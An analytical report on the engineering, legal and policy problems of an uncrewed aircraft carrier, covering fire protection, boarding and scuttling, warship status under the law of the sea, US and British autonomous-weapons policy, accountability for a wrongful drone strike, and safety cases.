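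Both trials pumped water instead of fuel, so they did not test the fire risk. Suppose a hose carrying 3,000 litres of fuel a minute splits on the example ship's deck. If a supervisor takes 30 seconds to stop the flow, 1,500 litres escape. A valve that closes automatically in two seconds would limit the spill to 100 litres. The supply ship's crew could also shut off the pump, but they might not see the leak. A trial with fuel and a deliberate leak would be a much better test of whether a carrier could refuel this way.

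### Using the absence of people

Because nobody is aboard, designers can use fire protection that would kill a crew. Air is about 21 per cent oxygen, and most ordinary fires go out when the level falls to around 12 per cent. Oil tankers already keep the oxygen in their cargo tanks at 8 per cent or less. An uncrewed carrier could keep its fuel pump rooms, cable spaces and parts of its magazines full of nitrogen throughout a voyage, so a fire would be unlikely to start there.

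The hangar would be harder to protect with nitrogen. If it held 30,000 cubic metres of air, lowering the oxygen to 12 per cent would take about 17,000 cubic metres of nitrogen. A generator producing 1,000 cubic metres an hour would need about 17 hours, and the gas would escape whenever an aircraft lift opened. Stored gas would act faster but might work only once. Nitrogen would not stop a bomb from exploding, because explosives contain their own oxygen, so the ship would still need water to keep its weapons cool.

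Designers could also leave out many of the doors and ducts that let fire, smoke and water spread. A crewed ship needs doors so that people can move between compartments, and somebody has to close them. A half-square-metre hole five metres below the waterline lets in about three tons of water a second, enough to fill a compartment of 2,000 cubic metres in about 11 minutes. If the compartment's walls hold, the ship takes on 5 per cent of its weight in water and can probably stay afloat without anyone plugging the hole.

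Water from the ship's own sprays is also a danger. Water that collects high in the ship runs to the lower side when the ship leans, which makes the ship lean further. The U.S. Navy found that during the *Bonhomme Richard* fire, naval architects understood this effect but did not know how much water had gathered on the upper decks, and the ship's list shifted suddenly on 15 July. An uncrewed ship would need water-level sensors and drains in every space with sprays, and supervisors prepared to turn the sprays off.

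Nobody would have to search for missing sailors, a task that complicated the firefighting on *Bonhomme Richard*. Supervisors could seal a burning section and let it burn out, or give up the whole ship, without endangering anyone aboard. Either choice could still be expensive, since damage to a ship of the same size cost the Navy over $3 billion. Sending people from the warship to save a burning carrier would put lives at risk again, so the navy should decide before the voyage which fires justify it.

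The evidence supports the claim that no existing ship could survive damage without people aboard, but not the broader claim that any carrier must have them. No crew could have saved *Forrestal*'s deck from the first explosion, and *Bonhomme Richard*'s crew failed to save the ship. But on *Shadwell*, people found and repaired damage that the machines had missed, and nobody has yet shown a robot doing that.

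### Boarding and capture

States have already seized small uncrewed craft. On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. The unarmed US survey ship *Bowditch* was close by and about to recover it. Its crew asked for the drone by radio, but the Chinese ship sailed away with it. China returned it five days later.

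Iran twice tried to seize US sail drones in 2022. These are seven-metre surface craft that use wind and solar power. In late August, a Revolutionary Guard ship took one in tow in the Gulf and released it about four hours later, after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. On 1 September, an Iranian frigate lifted two more from the Red Sea. Iran said they were a danger to shipping and returned them the next day without their cameras, after two US destroyers had approached.

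A 40,000-ton carrier is too heavy to lift out of the water, but boarders could easily land on its flat deck. In November 2023, Houthi fighters from Yemen landed a helicopter on the cargo ship *Galaxy Leader* and captured the ship and its crew. Boarders on an uncrewed carrier would have no hostages, so its navy could use force against them more freely. They might also expect a milder response, since taking an empty ship need not hurt anybody, and all the drone seizures ended without shooting.

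Supervisors could make a landing difficult by turning the ship, switching on the deck sprays or having robots park across the open deck. Locks would then delay anyone who landed, but an ordinary steel door would not hold for long. In the *Shadwell* test, sailors with a cutting torch got into the blocked compartment in about three minutes. A helicopter flying at 120 knots from the warship 20 nautical miles away would take ten minutes, plus launch time. A boat that took 40 minutes would probably arrive too late. The example ship would therefore need several barriers between the deck and its control equipment, or a much closer escort.

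Some people who come aboard may need help. Fishermen from a sinking boat might climb onto the carrier because it is the only ship in sight. If they opened a door into a compartment full of nitrogen, they could pass out before they noticed anything wrong, and so could anyone who went in after them. The ship would need warnings in several languages, a loudspeaker, and a safe space near the deck with air, water and a radio.

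### Erasing data and sinking the ship

Captors could extract information from the ship's computers, including its codes, its lost-link behaviour and how it recognizes targets. Overwriting ten terabytes of data at 500 megabytes a second would take more than five hours. The data should instead be kept encrypted, so that destroying the key makes it unreadable in less than a second. Boarders could block an order to destroy the key by cutting the power first, so the memory holding it should have its own battery and erase itself if someone opens its case.

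A faulty sensor could also trigger erasure by registering a maintenance robot as an intruder, and the ship might lose its charts in the middle of a storm. Designers could keep navigation and firefighting software separate from the secret data, so that erasing the data would not endanger the ship. Erasure would not stop captors from taking apart the aircraft, radars or missiles.

Deliberately sinking the ship, or *scuttling* it, would keep most of that equipment out of reach if the water was deep enough. If the example ship could take on 20,000 tons of water before it sank, scuttling would take at least 22 minutes with four half-square-metre openings eight metres below the surface, which would admit about 15 tons a second at first. Boarders might close the valves in that time. Explosive charges would be quicker, but a fire, a fault or someone with a stolen key could set them off and destroy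 the ship.

Sinking the carrier could kill the boarders, some of whom might be fishermen or a salvage crew who thought the ship was adrift. It would also endanger rescuers, because fuel and weapons can explode as a ship sinks. Explosions during the *Bonhomme Richard* fire twice forced people to leave the pier. The carrier's wreck could leak thousands of tons of fuel, and in shallow water it could block a shipping lane and leave its weapons within reach of divers.

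The navy could reduce these risks by limiting scuttling to deep water, requiring a camera search and a broadcast warning first, and pumping fuel into protected tanks. These steps take time, which boarders could use to stop the sinking. Where people might be aboard, an escort that can retake the ship is a better safeguard than a scuttling order.

### A reactor with nobody aboard

A nuclear-powered carrier could sail for years without refuelling its engines, which would remove one of the hardest jobs to do without a crew. It would still need fuel for its aircraft, and a reactor would make the ship much more dangerous to abandon.

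Unlike a diesel engine, which stops producing heat soon after its fuel is cut off, a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the radioactive material left by fission continues to decay. The French carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, which is close to the example ship in size, has two reactors that each produce about 150 megawatts of heat. Immediately after a shutdown from full power, such a pair would still produce roughly 20 megawatts, falling to about 4 after an hour and 1.5 after a day. At 1.5 megawatts, the heat can still boil away more than two tons of water an hour.

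Some reactors can circulate their cooling water without pumps, but the heat still has to reach the sea. If a fire or flood prevented that and nobody could repair the damage, the fuel could melt. Supervisors could let a burned-out diesel ship drift under guard for a week, but on a nuclear ship they would have to confirm within hours that the reactor's cooling was working, and might have to send engineers into the damaged ship to restore it.

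Capture would also be more serious, because American naval reactors use uranium enriched enough for nuclear weapons. A captor would gain this material as well as military secrets, although removing it from a reactor would be slow and hazardous. Scuttling would put the reactor on the seabed, where the navy might have to check for leaks for decades, as the US Navy has done at the wrecks of the submarines *Thresher* and *Scorpion*. Other countries might also refuse to let a damaged, uncrewed nuclear ship into their ports. A ship with conventional engines would need regular refuelling at sea, but the navy would have far more time to decide what to do if it lost control of the ship.

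## Who would command the ship in law, and who would answer for its weapons

If another country seized an uncrewed carrier or refused to let it pass, the two governments would probably argue about whether it was legally a warship. Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces and carry the external marks of its nationality. A commissioned officer whose name is on the service list must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The United States has not joined the convention, but it is party to a 1958 treaty with nearly the same definition.

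An uncrewed carrier could easily belong to a navy and carry its markings. It could meet the other two conditions only if the officer and crew don't have to be aboard.

### Whether the crew has to be aboard

The argument that remote personnel are enough to satisfy Article 29 starts from its wording, which does not include "on board". The French text, which has equal authority, describes a ship "whose crew" is subject to military discipline and has no equivalent of the English verb "manned". The argument also draws on the definition's origins in a 1907 treaty on turning merchant ships into warships. That treaty followed the abolition of privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to attack an enemy. Governments wanted to ensure state control of every ship that fought in a state's name, and an officer on a warship 20 nautical miles away can provide that control. Many governments already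 treat drones flown from the ground as military aircraft, although the traditional definition of a military aircraft also includes a military commander and crew.

The opposing argument relies on the ordinary meaning of "manned". When governments adopted the convention in 1982, a ship with nobody aboard was plainly unmanned. The argument is stronger when the ship loses its communications link. A submarine that cannot reach its headquarters still has a captain aboard who can change its orders. When an uncrewed carrier loses contact, its commanding officer's orders remain in force, but nobody can change them until the link returns.

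The argument for remote command is the better one while the communication links work, because it serves the rule's purpose and departs little from its wording. It is weaker for a ship that fights for hours out of contact. No court has decided the question for a vessel of this size, and a rival government could choose whichever reading suited it.

A navy could improve its legal position by appointing a named commissioned officer to command the carrier, separately from the captain of the supervising warship, and by assigning every supervisor to the carrier's crew on military orders. Contractors could repair the software but should not stand watch, because they are not under military discipline. If an escort took over after the warship sank, a named officer aboard the escort would have to become the carrier's commander at the same moment. The order of authority stored on the carrier would therefore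 need to list officers as well as ships.

### Immunity and the right to fight

In peacetime, an uncrewed carrier would have a good claim to immunity even if it was not legally a warship. On the high seas, warships are completely immune from the jurisdiction of every state but their own. The convention gives the same immunity to other ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service, without mentioning their crews. When China took the *Bowditch*'s underwater drone in 2016, the Pentagon called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel", although it could not carry a crew. Immunity does not protect a ship from capture by an enemy in war.

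A bigger problem is whether the ship would have the right to fight. Among ships, the customary law of naval warfare allows only warships to attack the enemy, stop and search merchant vessels, or enforce a blockade. A naval auxiliary, such as a supply ship, may defend itself but not attack. If an uncrewed carrier counted as an auxiliary, the navy could not use it for any of these purposes, but it would still be a lawful target.

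A government might answer that the carrier only supports its aircraft, which do the attacking and have their own legal status as military aircraft. That could work for a ship that refuelled unarmed drones, but it is much less convincing for one whose robots bring up missiles and load them for each mission. The government could also call the carrier part of the warship's equipment, like a torpedo or a small boat. This is hard to accept for a 40,000-ton ship that may be several times the size of the warship, and it fails when the shore centre takes over from the warship.

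An enemy could lawfully attack a building on shore from which officers directed the ship's strikes. If the building were in a neutral country, that country might be accused of violating its neutrality.

Warship status also brings duties near other countries' coasts. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through territorial waters, but launching or landing aircraft there makes their passage no longer innocent. A lost-link plan that recovered every aircraft wherever the carrier was could break this rule. The coastal state may order a warship that ignores its laws to leave, so remote supervisors would have to hear and answer radio calls to the ship.

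### Lookout and rescue

The international collision regulations of 1972 apply to warships as well as merchant ships. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing", and by any other suitable means, at all times. On a strict reading, a person has to look and listen. A looser reading would accept cameras and microphones that feed a supervisor's console, and might accept software that detects other ships during a ten-minute outage. The IMO's code excludes warships, so it does not settle the question. Under either reading the carrier would need microphones, because in fog a small boat's horn may be the first sign of the boat.

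A crewed bridge can still keep a poor lookout. In June 2017 the American destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The Navy found that lookouts were watching only the port side, while the dangerous traffic was to starboard. It removed the captain, the second-in-command and the senior enlisted sailor. An uncrewed carrier's cameras could cover both sides all the time, but its navy would have to decide which officers answer for a failure.

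Under the rules, a vessel launching or recovering aircraft counts as restricted in its ability to manoeuvre, so most other ships under engine power must keep clear of it, provided it shows the right lights or shapes. Having no crew gives a carrier no additional priority. A navy could not claim that a ship designed to sail without a crew is "not under command", because that category is for ships that an exceptional circumstance has left unable to manoeuvre. If the steering failed, however, the carrier would belong in that category and should automatically switch on two red lights, one above the other.

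Rescue is harder without a crew. Under Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states must require the master of a ship to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, as far as possible without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires both sides to take all possible measures to find and collect survivors after a battle at sea. Neither treaty makes an exception for ships without crews.

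Suppose 12 people are in a life raft ten nautical miles from the example carrier and 30 from its warship. The carrier could arrive in half an hour, and the warship, at 30 knots, in an hour. The carrier could shelter the raft from the wind, drop more rafts and supplies, and send an aircraft to keep the survivors in view, but it could not lift an unconscious person out of the water. A helicopter from the warship could reach them in about 15 minutes at 120 knots, so the supervisors would probably meet the duty by sending both the carrier and the helicopter.

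A navy could argue that the law requires a ship to do only what it is able to do, but without some limit, that argument would let navies escape the duty by building ships that were unable to help. An uncrewed carrier also has fewer excuses than other ships for staying away, because it has no crew to endanger. It would need at least ladders or a rescue platform near the waterline, and a safe space near the deck for shipwrecked fishermen. Enemy survivors would become prisoners of war on a ship with nobody to guard them or treat their wounds.

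### Directive 3000.09 as issued in 2023

International law leaves each country to work out how its weapons will comply. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the version of 25 January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

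The Pentagon deliberately left "appropriate" undefined. US officials have said that the right level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. The directive does not require a human in the loop. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) lists that supposed requirement among the myths about American policy. Horowitz worked on the directive's revision as a Pentagon official, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

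The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, instead of a single target. "Any enemy frigate" is too general to count as a specific group, so a drone sent to look for one would be an autonomous weapon.

The directive limits the time and area of an attack and also requires clear procedures for operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the policy as requiring that people remain able, in practice, to understand, intervene in and override the system. The directive's text is less demanding, because its definition of an autonomous weapon includes those that attack without further intervention. Only the "operator-supervised" subgroup must let a person end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage.

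The directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. The failures it covers include those caused by jamming, false signals, decoys, coding errors and human mistakes. Testers must look for behaviour nobody anticipated and check after each software change that the safety features still work. Before a weapon enters service, they must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

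Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before it enters service, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. A substantial change in the algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. A drone approved for the open ocean might therefore need another review before it searched for targets in a strait full of ferries. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need, but the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

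The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, so outsiders cannot easily check how well it works.

### What the directive would cover on a carrier

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover navigation alone, even if software steers the carrier across an ocean. No published ruling applies the directive to an uncrewed carrier, so the table is an interpretation of the 2023 text.

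| Function on the example ship | Position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Steering, engines and collision avoidance | Outside |
| Robots that tow or fuel aircraft | Outside |
| Unarmed scouting or refuelling drones | Outside |
| Robots that load missiles | Unclear; the robots choose no targets, but weapon safety rules would apply |
| A drone attacking a frigate that a supervisor selected | Covered as semi-autonomous; no senior review |
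| A drone searching an area for any enemy warship | Covered as autonomous; senior review before development and before service |
| A gun that shoots down missiles while a supervisor can stop it | Covered; exempt from senior review |
| A gun that shoots down missiles while the link is down | Covered; probably needs senior review |

The exemption for the supervised gun comes from a clause about weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vessels. It applies only if an operator can supervise the weapon and its targets are equipment rather than people, so a gun that fired by itself at boarders would not qualify. A gun that fired at missiles would seem to lose the exemption if jamming cut off the supervisor, which is when an uncrewed ship would most need the gun. A navy that wanted its defences to work without a link would do better to seek senior approval before the ship sailed.

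Navigation is also hard to separate from the use of weapons. Collision-avoidance software chooses no targets, but the same software might steer the carrier to the place from which its aircraft attack. If a faulty position led a drone to search the wrong area and carry out a wrongful strike, the cause would lie in a system that the directive had never required anyone to test as a weapon.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

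On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Published reports up to early December mention no revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without announcing it, as it did with its targeting guidance in April, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. By law the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of a change.

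The memorandum gives little indication of what the revision should contain. It calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews. It also calls for AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Commanders remain accountable for meeting their obligations.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June (Gallego 2026), Senator Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the speed of the revision. He warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead autonomous weapons to attack American forces or civilians in allied countries. An ally might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy who knew this could provoke an accident by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Gallego asked whether anyone had studied that threat, how often allies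 were told about autonomous weapons crossing their territory, and who was responsible for limiting harm to civilians.

His concern about allies applies strongly to a carrier because it would need foreign ports and would pass through narrow straits. After one bad strike by any of its drones, a host country might refuse the carrier itself entry to port.

In the same week, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put much of the existing policy into law. Its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 would require human supervision, a way to intervene in or end an attack, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also write the 2023 review process into law and set up a collection of reports on failures and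 near misses. The committee still urged the Pentagon to make the most of the technology.

The draft does not describe what human judgement would look like in practice, as NOTUS pointed out. It could also be difficult to enforce, because the Pentagon office that would judge whether the tests were good enough faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. When an uncrewed carrier's links are down, the requirement for manual control raises the same difficulty as the warship definition.

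Written requirements also do not ensure that anyone follows them. In October the GAO reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons and some at an early stage. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A supervisor on the warship would rely on such monitoring to learn that the drones had begun to misidentify ships.

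### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to build and supply autonomous systems for all the services. A team called Project Agincourt is planning it. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the headquarters partly working by 1 October.

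The president can create a command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the command may need legislation to control its own budget and purchases. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes a similar proposal in the Senate's draft defence act for a robotics command with its own budget line, career fields and power to run operational tests. The House had no such provision. By December, support in Congress looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary could delegate powers he already has, according to the planning memo.

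The published plans do not explain what authority the new command would have over ships. Today the US Navy builds, crews and maintains warships, and a regional commander directs their operations. The new command might only supply and test software, or it might instead train the supervisors or run uncrewed vessels through its own naval branch. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the command's planners have promised to strengthen the services and let each region choose its own mix of systems. That promise suggests that the Navy would keep its ships.

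On the example ship, the division of authority could matter within minutes. The new command might find a dangerous fault in the drones' software and want to ground them while the regional commander needs them to protect a convoy. Someone would have to decide whether the new command, which supplies the software, can overrule the regional commander, who directs the operation. The carrier's commanding officer should not receive conflicting orders from both.

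### Britain's policy

Britain puts more emphasis on control. Its Joint Service Publication 936, a directive of November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. The wider policy behind it, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The British government has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, whereas American policy permits them after review.

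The two policies may differ less in practice than in wording. "Context-appropriate" is as flexible as the American "appropriate", and neither policy specifies how long before a strike a person must make the decision. If a British carrier's drones lost their links, letting them search for any enemy warship would be hard to reconcile with the government's statement, but letting them finish attacks that a supervisor had approved might be acceptable.

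Joint Service Publication 936 applies to AI throughout British defence, so it would cover AI that steered a carrier or controlled its deck robots. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so an American carrier's navigation software would have to meet other standards. The British approach suits an uncrewed carrier better, because a navigation fault can lead to a wrongful strike.

### One wrongful strike

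Suppose a supervisor on the warship approves an attack on three enemy frigates sailing together 200 nautical miles away. An armed drone leaves the carrier at 400 knots, and ten minutes later jamming cuts its link. Over the next 20 minutes the frigates separate, and at 25 knots each could end up anywhere in a circle of about 220 square nautical miles. The drone searches for them, mistakes a ferry for a frigate and kills 30 civilians.

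Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises the same problem with a formation of tanks that scatters before a swarm of drones arrives. The drones began as semi-autonomous weapons because a person chose the formation as their target. Once the tanks have scattered, it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible for what the drones hit.

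**The commander** who ordered the mission had a duty to take feasible precautions. An investigator would ask whether the commander knew about the ferry route, expected jamming, or could have ordered the drone to turn back if the frigates separated. An honest mistake is not normally a war crime, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent, knowledge or, in some courts, recklessness. Command responsibility does not fit well either, because it applies to commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a drone cannot commit a crime. The most likely consequences are punishment for dereliction of duty, which can include negligence under US military law, or removal by the navy, which requires no trial.

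**The supervisor** who approved the target would be judged on what the screen showed at the time. Approving a strike on three frigates that really were frigates was correct. If the picture was an hour old, or showed a ferry beside them, approval may have been negligent. The supervisor could do nothing after the link failed, but an inquiry might unfairly blame them because they took the last human action before the strike. If the navy had given one officer ten drones and 30 seconds for each decision, much of the fault would lie with whoever set up the watch.

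**The approving officials** in Washington would bear some responsibility if they had allowed the weapon into service without adequate tests, or signed a waiver. They would be unlikely to face criminal charges for a decision made years earlier about a whole type of weapon, but the documents they signed would still show what they had known. If they had approved the drone only for the open ocean and a regional commander used it near a ferry route, responsibility would shift towards that commander, because the 2023 directive required commanders to use the weapon in line with its testing and approval.

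**The developer** might be sued if its code misidentified a ferry as a frigate. In the United States, it could raise a defence that the Supreme Court recognized in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The defence protects a military contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that hid a bad test result would lose that protection. Courts have also rejected some claims against contractors because the claims arose from combat.

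American policy also reduces the developer's control. NSPM-11 requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon now expects AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. There are good reasons not to let a company switch off a warship, but a company that cannot limit or stop the use of its software has a stronger argument that the navy should answer for that use.

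**The state** is the easiest to hold responsible, because international law attributes the acts of armed forces to their state. The victims' country would have to show that the strike broke a rule, for example because the attacker had not taken feasible precautions, but it would not have to prove that any particular officer meant to kill civilians. It might also struggle to find a court with the power to hear the case.

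Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the 2023 directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability. The example partly supports that criticism, because several people might each have made a small error, and none might have done enough to deserve punishment for 30 deaths. This can also happen on a crewed ship. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the aircraft for a fighter. The United States did not punish the captain. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

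On the *Vincennes*, however, investigators could question the people who had been in the control room. After the drone strike, they would most need to know why the software had classified the ferry as a frigate. The record of that decision might have been lost with the drone, since the failed link would have stopped it from sending anything back. The Senate committee's rule on keeping records would help only if the drone carried a recorder that could survive, or if the navy could repeat the decision in a simulator. The simulation would require an exact copy of the software the drone carried on that flight, including any update made that morning.

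## What a safety case for the ship would have to show

Before a navy sent an uncrewed carrier to sea, someone would have to decide that the ship was safe enough. Britain's armed forces and many hazardous industries use a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case for the example ship to cross an empty ocean would not cover launching armed aircraft near a ferry route. Successful trials alone would not show that the ship was safe enough, because each trial covers one stretch of sea and one version of the software.

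### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim, for example that the carrier will not run down a fishing boat. The evidence might be a radar trial in which the ship detected a ten-metre boat at three nautical miles. The argument connects the two by showing that the carrier takes nine minutes to cover that distance at 20 knots and needs four minutes to turn clear. Once engineers have written this reasoning down, a critic can challenge a particular step. The trial may have used a steel boat in calm water, while many fishing boats are wooden and hard to pick out among waves.

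Britain's procedure for defence projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), ranks arguments by strength. The strongest are deductive arguments, whose conclusions follow from the evidence. Next are inductive arguments, which go beyond the evidence, as when 200 clean landings support a claim about the next one. The weakest rely on expert judgement or custom. Because no uncrewed carrier exists, much of the first safety case for one would rest on judgement, which evidence from trials would gradually have to replace.

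### British and American practice

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), also known as Defence Standard 00-056, sets out the current British requirements. The contractor must support the safety case with several kinds of evidence, so that one faulty test cannot invalidate the whole argument. The contractor must also use methods that can find *counter-evidence*, meaning signs that the system may not meet its safety requirements. The ministry wants every risk to life to be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. For example, if another deck sensor would prevent some launch accidents, the navy must fit it unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

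The American counterpart is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, which dates from 2012. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) gives the current edition as an amended version from September 2023. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cites that version in test-centre rules issued in May.

Under the American standard, engineers identify each hazard, rate it, reduce it and check that the reduction worked, and an official then accepts whatever risk remains. The standard does not call for one overall argument. Each hazard's rating combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability. In the 2012 text, an accident that could kill someone or cost at least $10 million is catastrophic. The risk is high if such an accident is likely sometime in the system's life, serious if it is unlikely but possible, and medium if it is so unlikely that it may never happen.

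The two standards would treat the loss of an empty ship very differently. The British one covers harm to people and counts damage to equipment only where it puts lives at risk. A fire that destroyed the example ship in mid-ocean, with nobody near, might barely matter in a British safety case, but it would be catastrophic on the American scale. The American scale has the opposite weakness, because it puts a death and the loss of one expensive drone in the same category. A navy could assess danger to people and damage to property separately, so that nobody could trade one against the other without noticing.

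Rating hazards one at a time can also hide what they have in common. A ship might have 200 medium risks that all depend on the same camera. A single argument makes that shared dependence easier to see, and the navy could still use the American ratings as evidence in it.

Both standards rank physical safeguards above procedures and training. Under the American one, engineers should avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment where an accident could be catastrophic or critical. Human supervision is a procedure, and people supervising several machines miss things. It is therefore a weak safeguard, though the designers of an uncrewed carrier may be tempted to rely on it for every hazard.

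### Who would accept the case

In Britain the contractor may write the safety case but cannot accept the risk. Only an accountable person can judge that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. For the example ship, a project official with delegated responsibility for safety would authorize the report summarizing the case. The *duty holder*, a senior person responsible for the risks of operating the ship, would decide whether to use the ship. Specialist authorities would examine particular hazards, such as munitions. In the United States, an official accepts the risk, but a representative of equal rank from the command that will use the system must also agree to it.

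None of these people represents the fishing crews and merchant sailors the carrier might endanger. ASEMS calls for unclassified safety documents to be available to other government departments, safety regulators and authorized public representatives. That would give outsiders some access, though much of a warship's safety case would be secret.

Machine learning is difficult for both the British and American safety systems. Engineers normally trace each safety requirement to the part of the program that meets it. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that this may be impossible with machine learning and asks for a different argument instead. In the US, DSIAC's presentation *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) lists both guidance and requirements as missing. Slides published the same year by NDIA, an American defence industry association,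 reported 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E and raised the possibility of a successor, MIL-STD-882F.

### What York and the classification societies add

AMLAS (2021), a method for machine learning published by researchers at the University of York in England, fills part of this gap. It follows a learned component through six stages, from the definition of its role to its use in service, and gives a pattern for the argument at each stage. For a camera system that looks for people on the example ship's deck, AMLAS calls for training data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Ten thousand pictures of sailors standing in sunshine would not be complete, because the person most at risk might be an engineer lying beside a broken robot in the rain. The developers would also have to test the system on pictures they had not used to train it.

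A second York method, SACE (2022), covers the whole autonomous system. Engineers describe where the machine will operate and what decisions it will make, then look for situations in which those decisions could cause harm even though nothing has broken. Another stage deals with what happens when the machine leaves the conditions they planned for, which suits a ship with operating limits and fallback states. Engineers can use York's methods to help build the argument, but they still need trial results from the ship.

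Classification societies inspect ships against their own technical rules, and insurers and governments rely on their certificates. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* reports that the Norwegian society DNV updated its rules in 2024 to cover autonomous and remotely operated ships. A ship can earn separate approvals for navigation, engineering, operations and safety, and each approval records the mode of operation and where control is located. The example ship's engines might therefore qualify to run unattended before its navigation did. DNV also lists what remote operators should know about communication, navigation, machinery and cargo. The list does not cover landing aircraft or loading missiles, so the navy itself would have to judge the flight deck.

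DNV wants these ships to be at least as safe as conventional ones, which is hard to measure because an uncrewed ship could have fewer accidents than a crewed one and still be more dangerous. Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* that 54.2 per cent of the marine accidents and incidents investigated in Europe between 2015 and 2024 involved at least one human action. They note that removing the crew might prevent some of these, but the remaining accidents could do more damage with nobody aboard to contain it.

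The European Maritime Safety Agency has commissioned a tool with which assessors consider how bad the worst outcome would be, how well the safeguards would work and how often the ship meets conditions that could lead to harm. They do not have to guess how often software will fail. They also examine a supervisor's workload and response time when judging how effective that person would be as a safeguard.

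### An outline case for the example ship

The top claim could be that the example ship, within its stated operating limits, poses an acceptable risk to other seafarers, the crews that support it, civilians and friendly forces. For a first deployment, the limits might be:

- open sea at least 50 nautical miles from land
- waves of up to four metres
- the supervising warship within 20 nautical miles
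- no more than eight aircraft in the air
- nobody on the flight deck during launches and landings

The safety case would have to define "acceptable" with a number or a comparison, which the navy should choose before seeing the trial results. Nine smaller claims would support the main claim.

| Subject | Claim | Main evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The ship keeps clear of other vessels and the seabed | Months at sea; staged encounters with small boats | The encounter that causes an accident may be one nobody staged |
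| Deck and aircraft | Robots and aircraft do not hit each other or start fires | Thousands of moves, launches and landings, some with planted faults | Nobody has run a full flight deck without people |
| Munitions | Weapons stay safe until a person approves their use | Heat, drop and electrical tests; loading trials with dummy weapons | An aircraft may return with a damaged weapon that no robot can make safe |
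| Supervision | The watch team notices faults and deals with them in time | Long trials with normal staffing and unannounced faults | People pay closer attention when they know they are in a trial |
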